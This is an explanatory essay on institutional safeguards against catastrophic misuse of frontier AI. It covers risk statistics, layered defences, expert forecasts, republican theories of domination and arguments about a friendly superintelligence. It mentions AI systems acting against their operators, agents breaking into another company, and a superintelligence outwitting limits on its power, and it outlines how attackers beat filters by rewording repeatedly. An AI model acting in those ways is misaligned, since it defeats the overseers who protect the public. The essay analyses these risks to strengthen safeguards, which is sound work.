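# Institutional safeguards against rare, catastrophic misuse of frontier AI

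## Why rare catastrophes are hard to guard against

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems write software, answer questions in biology and chemistry, and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The companies that build them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are called frontier developers. Most use of frontier AI is harmless, but the abilities that make it useful could also help someone kill a great many people or bring down a political order. Institutions have to prepare for an event that probably won't happen this year but would be irreversible.

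Such an event could result from misuse or loss of control. In misuse, a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause serious harm. In loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' instructions in ways they cannot promptly stop or reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended. A perfectly obedient AI would eliminate loss of control but not misuse, because it would also obey people who want to cause harm. A safeguard is any rule, technical barrier, person or body meant to prevent, detect or limit either kind of event.

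### Who could do the harm

A holder is anyone who can use a dangerous power. Frontier AI has four kinds of holder, which differ mainly in what could stop them from causing harm.

Outside users and thieves have no authority inside the developer. A user's requests run on the developer's computers, so the developer can refuse them, record them and close the account. A thief who copies the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, avoids these controls because he can run the model without the developer. Insiders misuse access they are authorised to have, as when an engineer copies weights that her job requires her to handle. Leaders of companies or governments can order an insider to misuse that access, and can rewrite the rule that forbids it. The AI system itself joins this list once its operators give it enough access to act on its own.

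A safeguard that works well against one source of misuse may be useless against another. A filter on harmful requests stops many outside users, but not someone who steals the model's weights. Securing the weights stops thieves, but not a chief executive who has access to them.

### How little a quiet record proves

Much of safety engineering is trial and error. After an aeroplane crashes, for example, investigators find the cracked part and airlines replace it across the fleet. This works only if society survives the error well enough to learn from it and errors are common enough to study. A catastrophe from frontier AI might meet neither condition. Developers can learn from smaller incidents, such as the July 2026 intrusion in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But a small incident tests only the steps towards catastrophe that it reached. Sienicki and Sienicki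 treat the initiating failure, its spread, the failure of the barriers and the loss of any means of recovery as separate claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

Years without a catastrophe are evidence of safety, but very weak evidence. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is $p$ each year and the years are independent. The chance of $n$ quiet years in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that fits the record at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this gives $p \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred quiet years show only that the yearly risk is probably below 3%. To show in this way that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 quiet years.

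Pooling developers' records helps less than one might hope. Ten developers that each go a year without a catastrophe provide ten developer-years of evidence, so together they would reach the required 30,000 in 3,000 calendar years. But this calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every developer-year. Developers keep replacing their systems with more capable ones, and an old model's years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about a new model that can do things the old one couldn't.

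Small risks also accumulate. Suppose ten developers each run a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. Over twenty years, or 200 developer-years, the chance of no catastrophe is $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one. Each developer, looking only at its own operations, would see a risk of about 2% over the same period. That is a reason to make somebody responsible for the total. The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If the developers all share a weakness, the chance of at least one catastrophe is somewhat lower, but several may happen together.

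### Layers, and people who look for the gap

The usual remedy for an unreliable safeguard is to add another behind it. If three safeguards each fail 1 time in 100, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together 1 time in a million ($0.01^3$).

A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. It might lie in an administrator's account that controls all three layers, or in one AI model that does the screening in each. If such a fault occurs 1 time in 1,000, the three layers fail together about 1 time in 1,000. That is a thousand times the one-in-a-million rate found by multiplying their separate failure rates. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, so the developer would do better to spend the money on finding the shared fault. Sienicki and Sienicki give the same warning about whole societies, arguing that when essential institutions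 depend on shared models or infrastructure, their failures may stop being isolated.

All this still treats failure as an accident, but an attacker can wait for a day when a safeguard isn't working. Suppose testers find that a filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests. An attacker who keeps rewording his request, with the same odds each time, has a 95% chance of getting through within 300 tries. Once he finds a wording that works, he can reuse it, and the filter's failure rate against him rises to nearly 100%. The testers' figure of 1 in 100 describes only the requests they sampled, and an attacker has no reason to limit himself to requests like those.

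Layered safeguards have the same weakness. If an attacker can tell from a refusal which layer stopped him, he can beat the first layer, keep what worked and start on the second. If each of three layers takes 100 tries on average to beat, he needs about 300 tries on average, rather than the million suggested by multiplying the layers' failure rates. An insider may not need to search at all, because she already knows where the gap is. A measured failure rate is therefore informative about an adversary only if the testers tried as hard as he will, with as much knowledge and as many attempts.

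### Three standards for judging a safeguard

The expected-harm standard values a safeguard by how much it reduces probability multiplied by severity. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that ten million people die comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year, and a safeguard that halves the chance saves 500 of them. This puts rare catastrophes on the same scale as road accidents, so a government can compare what it spends on each. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, recommends a similar approach, ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact and allotting effort in proportion. The weakness of this approach is that the result depends on the probability estimate, so someone who thinks the chance is 250 times higher gets 250,000 expected deaths a year from the same formula. The formula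 also treats ten million deaths at once as no worse than 1,000 a year for 10,000 years, which is doubtful because losing so many people at once could destroy a society's institutions.

Under a fixed probability limit, the regulator names a frequency and the designer has to show that the harm stays below it. In US aviation, *AC 25.1309-1*, a guidance document of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), says that each catastrophic failure condition of an aircraft's systems must have an average probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this number to an estimate of four system-related accidents per ten million hours. The target became less than one, which was divided by an assumed 100 failure conditions per aircraft to give one in a billion for each. Nuclear regulators are looser. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) insists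 that its figures are goals and not limits. It holds that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of prompt death from all other accidents, with a matching figure for cancer. The NRC (1997) acknowledged that its policy statement set no number for damage to a reactor core, although its advisory committee later worked with 1 in 10,000, according to the NRC (2000).

Nobody has shown by observation that an airliner meets the one-in-a-billion figure, because by the rule of three that would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe for each failure condition. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts that they can test by the thousand. A frontier developer can write a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, but it has no comparable failure rates for thieves, disloyal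 employees or presidents. Developers could more easily adopt another aviation rule, which requires designers to show that no single failure will cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), designers should also assume further failures on the same flight, unless the combination is itself extremely improbable.

The robustness standard goes further in that direction by requiring a safeguard to prevent the harm even if the holder's intentions or the circumstances change. The idea comes from republican political theory, in which freedom means non-domination, or not being subject to a power that others could use against you unchecked. Suppose a chief executive can order engineers to remove a model's filters without anyone else's approval, and everyone agrees that she never would. This arrangement is nearly harmless when judged by expected harm,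 but it fails the robustness standard because it depends entirely on her not changing. If the order also needed the signature of someone she cannot dismiss, the arrangement would be robust to a change in her alone. But two signatories can conspire, and so can ten, so whoever applies the standard has to decide which changes count, which again requires some judgement of likelihood.

### What experts expect

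The study by Saeri and colleagues is the broadest recent attempt to quantify these dangers. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, participants who claimed relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm, such as the lasting entrenchment of authoritarian rule.

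They did this once for a business-as-usual scenario, with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the risks closest to misuse and loss of control.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
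| Weapons and cyberattacks (deliberate use by people) | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and wealth in those who control AI | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |

Of the 24 risks, 18 reached at least 10% under business as usual, and none fell below 5% even with the measures in place. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results as a high joint probability, because they did not ask for one and the risks are probably correlated. The 18 therefore cannot reliably be combined by the method used above for the ten developers, which would give a more than 90% chance of at least one catastrophe.

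A 21% chance over five years is between 4% and 5% a year, hundreds of times the 1 in 10,000 of the worked example, so if the panel is right, these events are not rare. The estimates may be too high, though. Some participants nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks in their own field, where concern may be greatest. The definition of catastrophe is also broad enough to include a cyberattack that costs more than $100 billion but kills no one. Forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter threshold, about 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The study's ranking of the dangers may be more useful than its percentages, and it puts deliberate misuse and the concentration of power near the top.

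### Are the probabilities guesswork?

Some critics would discard the percentages altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay about human extinction in particular, considers three ways a forecaster could justify a probability and rejects each. The first is to use past cases, as car insurers do, but no past case resembles extinction by AI. The second is to derive the probability from a theory. This works tolerably well for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but no such theory covers technology and politics. The third is to cite the forecaster's record, but the essay argues that a record cannot, in practice, reveal a habit of inflating tiny risks. If two forecasters both knew the true probability of everything, but one never gave a forecast below 1%, it would take about a hundred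 million forecasts to tell from their scores which was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay on existential risk, contrasts AI with Covid. Epidemiologists could check models built on hospital data against actual deaths, but no model links current laboratory findings about AI to a probability of extinction. The essay also argues that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could not reasonably reject, and that a hunch expressed as a precise number does not qualify.

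Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group put it at 0.1% and a worried group at 25%. Lohn proposes using two numbers, Belief and Plausibility, to avoid combining randomness and ignorance in one. Suppose you have seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence guarantees a star on one face in six, so the Belief in a star is 1/6. It rules out a star on only two faces, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3. A policymaker would want to know what evidence lies behind an expert's estimate of 25% for an AI catastrophe. The expert might have good evidence against it and some for it, or she might have almost no evidence, in which case her Belief could be 0.1% and her Plausibility 99.7%.

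The objection is also weaker for more ordinary harms. Lohn notes that cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them. In Breakthrough Journal, two self-described sceptics of talk about "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity, accept that governments, criminals and others could do terrible damage with AI tools. They say that extinction is the wrong yardstick for AI safety.

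Uncertainty about the risk does not favour inaction. One reader of the essay on existential risk replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that restricting AI would be unnecessary or, as the essay also claims, that it would increase the danger. The essay recommends policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader would add that these policies should also help if the risk is high.

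How much the dispute matters depends on the cost of the safeguard. A doctoral researcher writing on Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests starting from the decision and asking what probability would change it. Suppose a government values a life at $10 million, so that ten million deaths count as a loss of $100 trillion, and a safeguard costing $100 million a year halves the yearly chance of that loss. The safeguard pays for itself if the chance is above 1 in 500,000. People who put the chance at 1 in 10,000 and people who put it at 1 in 40 differ by a factor of 250, but both should buy it. Now suppose a ban on larger models would remove the danger entirely at a cost of $2 trillion a year. The ban pays for itself only if the yearly chance is above 1 in 50, so only the group that puts it at 1 in 40 should support it. The case against using these probabilities is therefore strongest for sweeping,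 expensive restrictions and much weaker for inexpensive safeguards such as a second signature or a better lock.

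## A general who keeps his own nuclear missiles

The robustness standard comes from a theory of freedom. In a well-known objection to that theory, the philosopher Gerald Gaus (2002), in *Backwards into the Future*, imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s and maintained them as a hobby. The general never fired one, and he gave them up at the end of the decade. Gaus was among the people he could have killed, but knew nothing about him.

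Gaus grants that he was a little less secure while the general had the missiles. But he finds it "downright counterintuitive" to claim that he was also less free, and that he became freer on the day the general gave them up, even though the general had never changed anything Gaus could do.

This disagreement about the word "freedom" also affects what a government should do about the general. If Gaus is right, the general is a small risk, and the government should spend only as much on disarming him as a small risk justifies. If his opponents are right, people within range of the missiles have already lost something, however unlikely the general is to fire, and they have a claim to have his power removed or checked.

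### The kindly master

Gaus is criticising Philip Pettit, the philosopher behind the most discussed modern account of non-domination. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Frank Lovett and Pettit (2019) define non-domination for a single choice. A person, A, is free to choose whether to do something to the extent that no other individual or organised group, B, has the uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in that choice. Interference includes physically stopping A, punishing her, threatening her and deceiving her about her options. Republicans disagree about who must control B's ability to interfere. Some say A must do so herself, directly or indirectly, while others accept control by laws or by other people who take her side. They agree that the control must work whatever B wants.

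Republican theorists usually illustrate domination with a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. They consider the slave unfree because he does everything by his master's permission, which the master could withdraw tomorrow. He would count as free if freedom were simply the absence of interference. Lovett and Pettit accept that a kind master's slave may be better off than a cruel master's, but they hold that both masters dominate in the same sense. They say nineteenth-century husbands also dominated their wives, whether or not they ever coerced them, because the law allowed them to.

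Philosophers put this in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and it is nearby if it differs only modestly from the actual one. A world in which the general drinks too much one night or quarrels with his government is nearby, but one with different laws of physics is not. Non-domination requires that nobody interferes with you in the actual world or in nearby ones, especially those that differ only in what powerful people want. The slave fails this test because in a nearby world his master wakes up angry and beats him, and everyone within range of the general's missiles fails it because in a nearby world he launches them.

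### Possibility and probability

*Freedom from Fear* (2007), by Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson, instead treats people as unfree in proportion to how likely interference is. On this view, the general reduces everyone's freedom by a tiny amount, which is close to what Gaus's intuition suggests. The approach also fits ordinary life. In a country with working police, a stranger is so unlikely to attack you today that you ignore the risk, and it would be odd to call yourself unfree because of it.

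Suppose a slave flatters his master and so reduces the yearly chance of a beating from 10% to 1%. If freedom depends on that chance, the flattery has made him much freer. Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) reports Pettit's reply that nobody becomes free by pleasing the powerful, and that needing to please them is itself a sign of unfreedom.

Other critics think probability can capture what is right in this. Simpson describes their proposal as freedom from interference that takes account of probability over time. A master who has a 1% chance of turning violent in any month has a 97% chance of doing so within thirty years, so his slave has little freedom on the probabilistic view either. But the probabilistic view doesn't help with a reliably kind master, and Gaus's general is like that. He is safe as long as he is in charge of himself, and the disagreement is about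 whether that is good enough.

Pettit takes probability into account, but he treats powers that already exist differently from powers that might arise. If someone already has the power to interfere, even the possibility that he will use it unchecked counts against your freedom, whereas for a power that doesn't exist yet, only the likelihood of its arising counts. Alexander Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, gives Pettit's name for this position as "bounded probabilism" and traces it to *Freedom and Probability*, Pettit's 2008 comment on Goodin and Jackson. The stricter first rule applies to Gaus's general because he has working missiles, while the second would apply to a retired general who might buy some one day.

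Lovett and Pettit give probability a second role. Since no protection is total, they want it to make non-interference as probable as possible in each scenario where the powerful party wants to interfere, regardless of how probable that scenario is. This can be written as a formula. Let $w$ be the chance that a holder comes to want to cause a harm in a given year, $s$ the chance that he succeeds if he does, and $D$ the number of deaths. Then

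$$\text{expected deaths per year} = w \times s \times D.$$

The expected-harm standard uses the whole product, so a low $w$ can make up for a high $s$. Someone who cares about non-domination looks only at $s$. For the general, $w$ might be one in a million and $s$ close to 1. Old comrades who vouch for his character give evidence about $w$, but a lock he can't open would reduce $s$.

Lovett and Pettit suggest an "eyeball test" for how low $s$ has to be. Protection is sufficient when A can look B in the eye without B's ability to interfere giving A any reason for fear or deference. The test works reasonably well for husbands and employers, but it is less helpful for a general whom nobody has met, and it gives an engineer no figure to aim at. Not all republicans describe the role of likelihood in the same way. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, which is about people who fear rogue police officers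 and sexual harassers, Laborde (2024) states the republican theory as the view that we are unfree if we are subject to a risk of arbitrary interference.

### Whether the general dominates anyone

Some republicans avoid Gaus's conclusion by denying that the general dominates anybody. Lovett, in earlier work, and Christopher McCammon hold that domination requires a social relationship in which people take account of one another when they decide what to do, as a slave does when he plans his day around his master's moods. People who have never heard of the general don't take account of him in their decisions, so on this view he is dangerous but does not dominate them.

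Bryan replies that paying attention to the powerful is a common symptom of domination, not part of its definition. Pettit himself allows that someone can dominate you by manipulating your options without your knowledge. And if people found out about the missiles, they would have reason to adjust their behaviour to the general's wishes. Bryan seems right, because if domination required awareness, a newspaper that exposed the general would be creating the domination, and he could end it by hiding his missiles better. That would be a strange rule for designing safeguards, since secrecy is normally considered part of the problem.

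A different objection is harder to answer. Simpson reports Niko Kolodny's argument that the master wrongs the slave through the slave's inferior social standing, not through a loss of freedom. Matthew Kramer gives the example of a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but spends his life foraging and meditating. Kramer says that the giant dominates them without making them less free. Much of what is repugnant about slavery, such as the fear and the grovelling, is missing from both the giant's case and the general's, so the example of the kindly master supports Pettit's view of the general less than it first appears to. But the general could still kill a great many people and nobody could stop him, which might justify a demand for institutional checks even if "unfree" is the wrong word for his potential victims.

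### What the general reveals about institutions

Bryan accepts that the general dominates everyone within range, but he doesn't think this makes the theory absurd. He treats robustness as a litmus test for institutions rather than a direct measure of each person's freedom. On this reading, Gaus's example is useful for finding out how a private individual could have come to hold nuclear missiles. Bryan points to lax regulation of weapons and nuclear materials, and to weak enforcement of national and international law. He would introduce global mechanisms to track decommissioned weapons. He also considers what could protect people once the general has the missiles, such as missile defences, early detection of an attack and ways to alert the public. A country with all these protections may escape the general's power while a neighbour without them does not.

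An official could draw up that list without estimating how likely the general is to fire. Such estimates are poor, so this is the main practical attraction of Bryan's approach. Harrison Frye, another republican theorist, would go further and drop the talk of possible worlds, because he thinks what makes us free is some feature of the actual world that lets us choose independently of other people's wills. Bryan keeps possible worlds because we find out that a protection is missing by imagining a change in the holder's wishes.

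He places three limits on which threats count. The first is that only interference that results from someone's intentional action can dominate, so an earthquake can't. If a corroded circuit launched one of the general's missiles, people would die, but nobody would have dominated them by launching it. A safeguard against rare catastrophes has to cover accidents as well, so the robustness standard is broader than non-domination and also considers changes in circumstances. AI systems are hard to classify under this limit because people disagree about whether they have intentions.

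Bryan's second limit is that the interference must be able to undermine someone's standing as a citizen, as a nuclear attack clearly can. Trivial impositions don't count by themselves, though they are often part of a larger pattern that does.

The third is the range of possible worlds. Bryan leaves out worlds where human psychology or the laws of nature are substantially different, or where a society's political culture goes through a rapid and unforeseen revolution. He calls the test a rough device and doesn't try to draw the boundary exactly. But excluding sudden political change is a problem, because the collapse of the Soviet Union put men like Gaus's general in a position to keep missiles. An official in 1985 who set aside all such upheavals might have judged the Soviet command system safe. If the harm would be very great, it seems better to include some abrupt political changes.

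Domination is also very common by this test. The political theorist Paul Sagar applies Gaus's argument to OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, which could raise prices sharply without having to consider the people who would suffer. Sagar argues that if the mere possibility of such interference makes people unfree, then modern markets are a massive source of unfreedom. He takes this as a reason to reject Pettit's theory, whereas Bryan concludes that the world economy needs radical reform. In either case, a government can't use the test to decide whether to deal with the general or OPEC first, because both fail it. The government would have to consider how severe and how likely each harm is, which brings back the expected-harm standard.

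Bryan worries that the remedy could weaken a state's legitimacy. Robust protection against distant threats would need extensive national and global rules, and politicians would have to entrench them so that a shift in opinion couldn't undo them. But republicans also say that a state is legitimate only if its citizens control its direction. The more options the rules remove, the less citizens can decide, and the weaker the state's claim to legitimacy becomes. Bryan leaves open whether republicans can resolve this tension. It applies to any safeguard meant to survive the next election.

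### The coalition problem

If the general needed an accomplice to fire the missiles, republican theorists might say that he no longer dominates anyone, but the two could still fire them together. In *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem* (2011), the political scientist Keith Dowding raised the broader problem that people can combine to do what none of them could do alone. Simpson argues that this makes republican freedom impossible.

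Simpson's main example has three masters and one slave. No master can interfere with the slave on his own, but any two could together. In the first version, one master is eager to interfere and the other two are kind. Simpson says each kind master dominates the slave, since the slave would suffer if either changed his mind. In the second version, all three are kind. Simpson thinks the slave is still unfree, because he lives as he likes only by their joint permission and would still be wise to stay on good terms with them. If that is correct, any group that could overpower you by acting together dominates you, however decent its members are. Everyone who lives in society, including kings and presidents, is surrounded by such groups.

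A republican could answer that only individuals and organised bodies can dominate, so three uncoordinated masters don't dominate anyone. One of Simpson's two replies is that some powers clearly belong to people jointly. He imagines a nuclear launch that requires a president, a defence minister and the chair of the general staff to turn their keys at the same moment. None of them can launch alone, but it would be absurd to say that the power to launch doesn't exist.

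The other reply is that republicans need such joint powers themselves. They say that the state protects citizens from one another, and that the people protect citizens from the state by being ready to resist it. The people's power to resist lies in their capacity to combine, since they are not an organised body with a single will. Simpson argues that if this capacity counts as a real power against the government, it must also count as one against a single unpopular neighbour. Republicans must then accept either that the people can't control the state, which therefore dominates everyone, or that the people can control it and so dominate everyone themselves.

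Lovett and Pettit reply that many groups that could in principle act together can't currently do so. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park each evening. Any two residents of the area could overpower her if they attacked together, and two of them would like to. They still can't act together unless each knows that the other is willing, and knows that the other knows it. They also need an obvious plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society, a would-be attacker can't easily find an accomplice, because asking a neighbour to help assault a jogger is a considerable risk. Lovett and Pettit call a group that lacks this shared awareness and plan a potential team. A capable team can act as soon as its members want to, and only a capable team dominates.

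They contrast two cafés. In an ordinary one, the customers could conceivably gang up and throw you out, but they lack the shared understanding needed to do it. In a segregated Southern town in the early twentieth century, white customers all knew that if one of them ordered a Black customer to leave, the rest would back him up. The white customers therefore dominated that customer even when nobody said anything. This distinction also answers the dilemma about the people and the state. Citizens who share a memory of successful protest, and have civic groups ready to organise it, may be a capable team against a government that cancels an election. The same norms make it hard for them to unite against a random individual, because others would condemn anyone who proposed it.

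The answer is convincing for strangers in a park but weaker for small groups whose members know one another, and these are the groups that usually control dangerous things. Lovett and Pettit concede that two of Simpson's three masters might find it very easy to reach an understanding, and that the slave might then have good reason to fear them. They insist that this isn't yet domination, because the slave fears the probability that the masters will acquire a power they don't now have. That may be consistent, but it means that much of the danger from three masters, or three people with launch keys, still depends on how likely they are to reach an understanding.

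The two conditions are still useful to anyone who designs a safeguard with more than one key. The official procedure already gives the keyholders a plan for acting together, so they only need to discover that they want the same forbidden thing. A designer should make that discovery difficult and dangerous for them, for example by choosing keyholders from separate organisations with different loyalties and rewarding anyone who reports an improper approach. A chief executive and a deputy who owes her his job would be a poor choice, because they are close to being a capable team from the start.

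Simpson concludes more broadly that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue, because no institution can guarantee that the people who run it will never band together against someone. He is right, but one can still prefer a system that fails only if several independent people go wrong over one that fails if a single person does.

### A well-meaning developer

The trusted chief executive described earlier can have a model's filters removed on her own authority. Outside users get a filtered version. In this hypothetical case, the unfiltered model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, and an attack would kill ten million people. The developer can add either a better filter or a second key, but not both. With a second key, its systems would release an unfiltered copy only if someone the chief executive can't dismiss also approved. The numbers below are invented.

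| | Outside users | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious attempt each year ($w$) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds now ($s$) | 10% | 90% |
| Expected deaths a year now | 10,000 | 90 |
| Safeguard on offer | Better filter | Second key |
| Chance of success with the safeguard | 5% | 1% |
| Expected deaths a year with the safeguard | 5,000 | 1 |

The developer should buy the filter under the expected-harm standard, because it saves an expected 5,000 lives a year, compared with 89 for the second key. Under the robustness standard, it should buy the key, because the only safeguard against misuse by the chief executive is currently that person's own character.

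If the table is accurate, the robust choice is terrible, since it saves over 4,900 fewer lives a year in expectation. But the figure of 1 in 100,000 is little more than a favorable guess about the chief executive's character. No record could confirm it, and it doesn't cover her successor or what she might do under blackmail. If the true chance is above roughly 1 in 1,800, the second key saves more lives than the filter, and both standards favor it. The 90% figure is easier to check, because the board could run an exercise in which the chief executive demands an unfiltered copy and see whether anyone refuses. An assessor who uses the robustness standard therefore relies mostly on things she can test, while one who uses the expected-harm standard must also estimate someone's future intentions.

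In practice a second key is cheap, and the developer could probably buy both safeguards, so the standards would conflict only if the key itself did harm. Suppose it delays urgent vaccine research and causes 200 deaths a year in expectation. Under the expected-harm standard, the developer should refuse the key because it prevents only 89. A strict republican would keep it because ten million people shouldn't have to depend on one woman's goodwill. Gaus could fairly object that 111 more people would then die each year, on average, to remove a power that nobody had noticed and that she was never likely to use. With that many extra deaths, his objection seems stronger than the republican's answer, at least if the estimate of her intentions is roughly right. If the delays caused five deaths a year instead of 200, both standards would favour the key.

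The standards can also require the second key at different times. Before the developer trains the model, the dangerous power doesn't exist, so on Pettit's distinction only the likelihood that it will arise matters. Once training is finished, the chief executive has the power, and even the possibility that they could use it unchecked matters. A developer that accepts this would need a working second key before training ends. Under the expected-harm standard, it could wait until the estimated risk justified the expense.

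## A benevolent superintelligence that nobody can overrule

Gaus's general was dangerous because of his missiles, so a government strong enough to confiscate them could have ended his power. Some AI researchers worry about a superintelligence whose power nobody could take away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that if computers ever got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it and might, with luck, become their pets.

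Many people who worry about this try to work out how to make a superintelligence friendly, so that it would go on caring about human interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that the result would be disastrous even if they succeeded. His argument has four steps:

1. People should want to be free, and they are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices arbitrarily, meaning at its own pleasure and without having to respect their interests.
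3. A friendly superintelligence could do this, because only its own wishes would hold it back.
4. It would therefore dominate people however well it treated them, so they should not want it to exist.

### Three replies about friendliness

Defenders of friendly AI would dispute the third step. They might say that a friendly AI would interfere only for people's own good, so its power wouldn't be arbitrary. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because power used in people's interests leaves them free only if they could resist it.

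Even if a superintelligent AI acted as an executive, asking humanity first and carrying out whatever people decided, nobody could remove it if it stopped listening. Sparrow compares such an AI with the government of a free country, which has to justify its decisions in terms that citizens accept and give way if they remain unconvinced. He says the ultimate check on that government is the citizens' capacity to overthrow it. An AI might listen more patiently than any minister, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could outwit any attempt to limit its power.

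The comparison also suggests that people would have to preserve the AI's dependence on them. Citizens can overthrow a government largely because it depends on them, and soldiers, clerks and taxpayers can all stop cooperating. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would face a similar check, but only until it could replace them.

A defender could also suppose that the AI is guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He replies that the AI could still harm people if it wanted to, and that people are free only if it could not act against them. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. Locking in its motives would also lock in any mistake in its idea of what is good for people.

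Sparrow has no firm view on whether superintelligence is coming. He says only that if the risk is real, researchers should reconsider working on AI at all. Pettit distinguishes existing powers from powers that might arise. By that distinction, a future superintelligence dominates nobody today, and how much people should worry about it depends on how likely it is, so the argument still relies on disputed probabilities.

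### Looking a machine in the eye

People pass the eyeball test if they have no reason to fear or defer to those who could interfere with them. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) applies the test to the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter most for living well in a given society, such as speaking, moving house or making a contract. These choices don't need absolute protection, since social norms or the prospect of ostracism may be enough to restrain a rich neighbour.

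Sparrow says people would fail this test with a superintelligence. They would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as dogs please their owners to get fed, and even those who weren't afraid would know that they survived only because it let them.

Sparrow takes Pettit's eyeball test to show whether people feel dominated, and assumes that their feelings are usually accurate. Pettit makes the test depend on whether people have reason to be afraid, whatever they feel. A timid person may be free, and someone may be dominated without knowing it. Pettit's version suits AI better, because a superintelligence might be so pleasant that nobody feared it. Sparrow also argues that people can't relate as equals to something so much more capable. But republican citizens can be equally secure without being equally talented, and a less intelligent person can look a genius in the eye if the law protects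 him from her. Superior intelligence matters here only if it puts the AI beyond anyone's control.

### The same argument about God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replaces the friendly superintelligence with an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. If a friendly AI would still be a dominator, then so would God. The argument against AI therefore implies that we should hope God doesn't exist, so anyone who would welcome his existence, whether or not they believe in it, has to reject one of its steps.

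Luck rejects the claim that people should want to be completely free. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that sets out to destroy alien civilisations before they can become a threat. In one version its AI can't act against human interests and the slaughter goes ahead, while in the other the AI prevents it. The second future is better, although the AI in it dominates people. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while something is ready to stop them when stopping them is right. He compares this to parents' power over their children, which nobody could fully remove without damaging care and intimacy, though he accepts that adults are not children.

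This shows that domination can be worth accepting, which affects how people should decide about superintelligence. Luck compares the decision to boarding a plane. If the best outcome of a flight were a hijacking that ended after a few traumatic days, you would stay at home without asking about the odds of a crash, as long as staying at home was no worse. People can likewise reject superintelligence without knowing the odds if Sparrow is right that even the best case is bad, but they need to know the odds if the best case is good.

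Luck doesn't show that people would be free from domination under a friendly AI, and he isn't confident that such an AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate them. The comparison with God also assumes that the AI is good, which is the hardest thing to establish. God is good by definition or, as the philosopher Richard Swinburne argues, because goodness follows from his knowledge and freedom. Engineers would have to make an AI good, and somebody else would have to verify that they had succeeded before giving it power.

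### Overseers who can't follow the reasoning

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) treats verification as the main difficulty. He argues that political theorists have always assumed that governors and the governed have roughly comparable minds, which he calls cognitive comparability. Citizens can't judge a government's reasons if they can't follow them, or contest abuses they can't recognise.

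He draws six requirements from existing work on government and AI safety. He first tests each on an institution whose experts know more than their overseers, but by a manageable margin. He then applies all six to a superintelligence on favourable terms. It has a limited mandate that needs periodic renewal, human institutions may suspend or dissolve it, and it at least tries to do its job.

| Requirement | Existing institution | What Rost finds there | With a superintelligence |
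|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can citizens accept its right to decide? | COMPAS, proprietary software that scores offenders' risk of reoffending | A Wisconsin court let judges use it in 2016, with warnings, but couldn't make the developer reveal how it works | Citizens can't follow its reasons; needs new theory |
| Accountability: must it explain itself and face sanctions? | Central banks | Legislators can check inflation, question officials and replace them | All these checks weaken together; technical progress may help |
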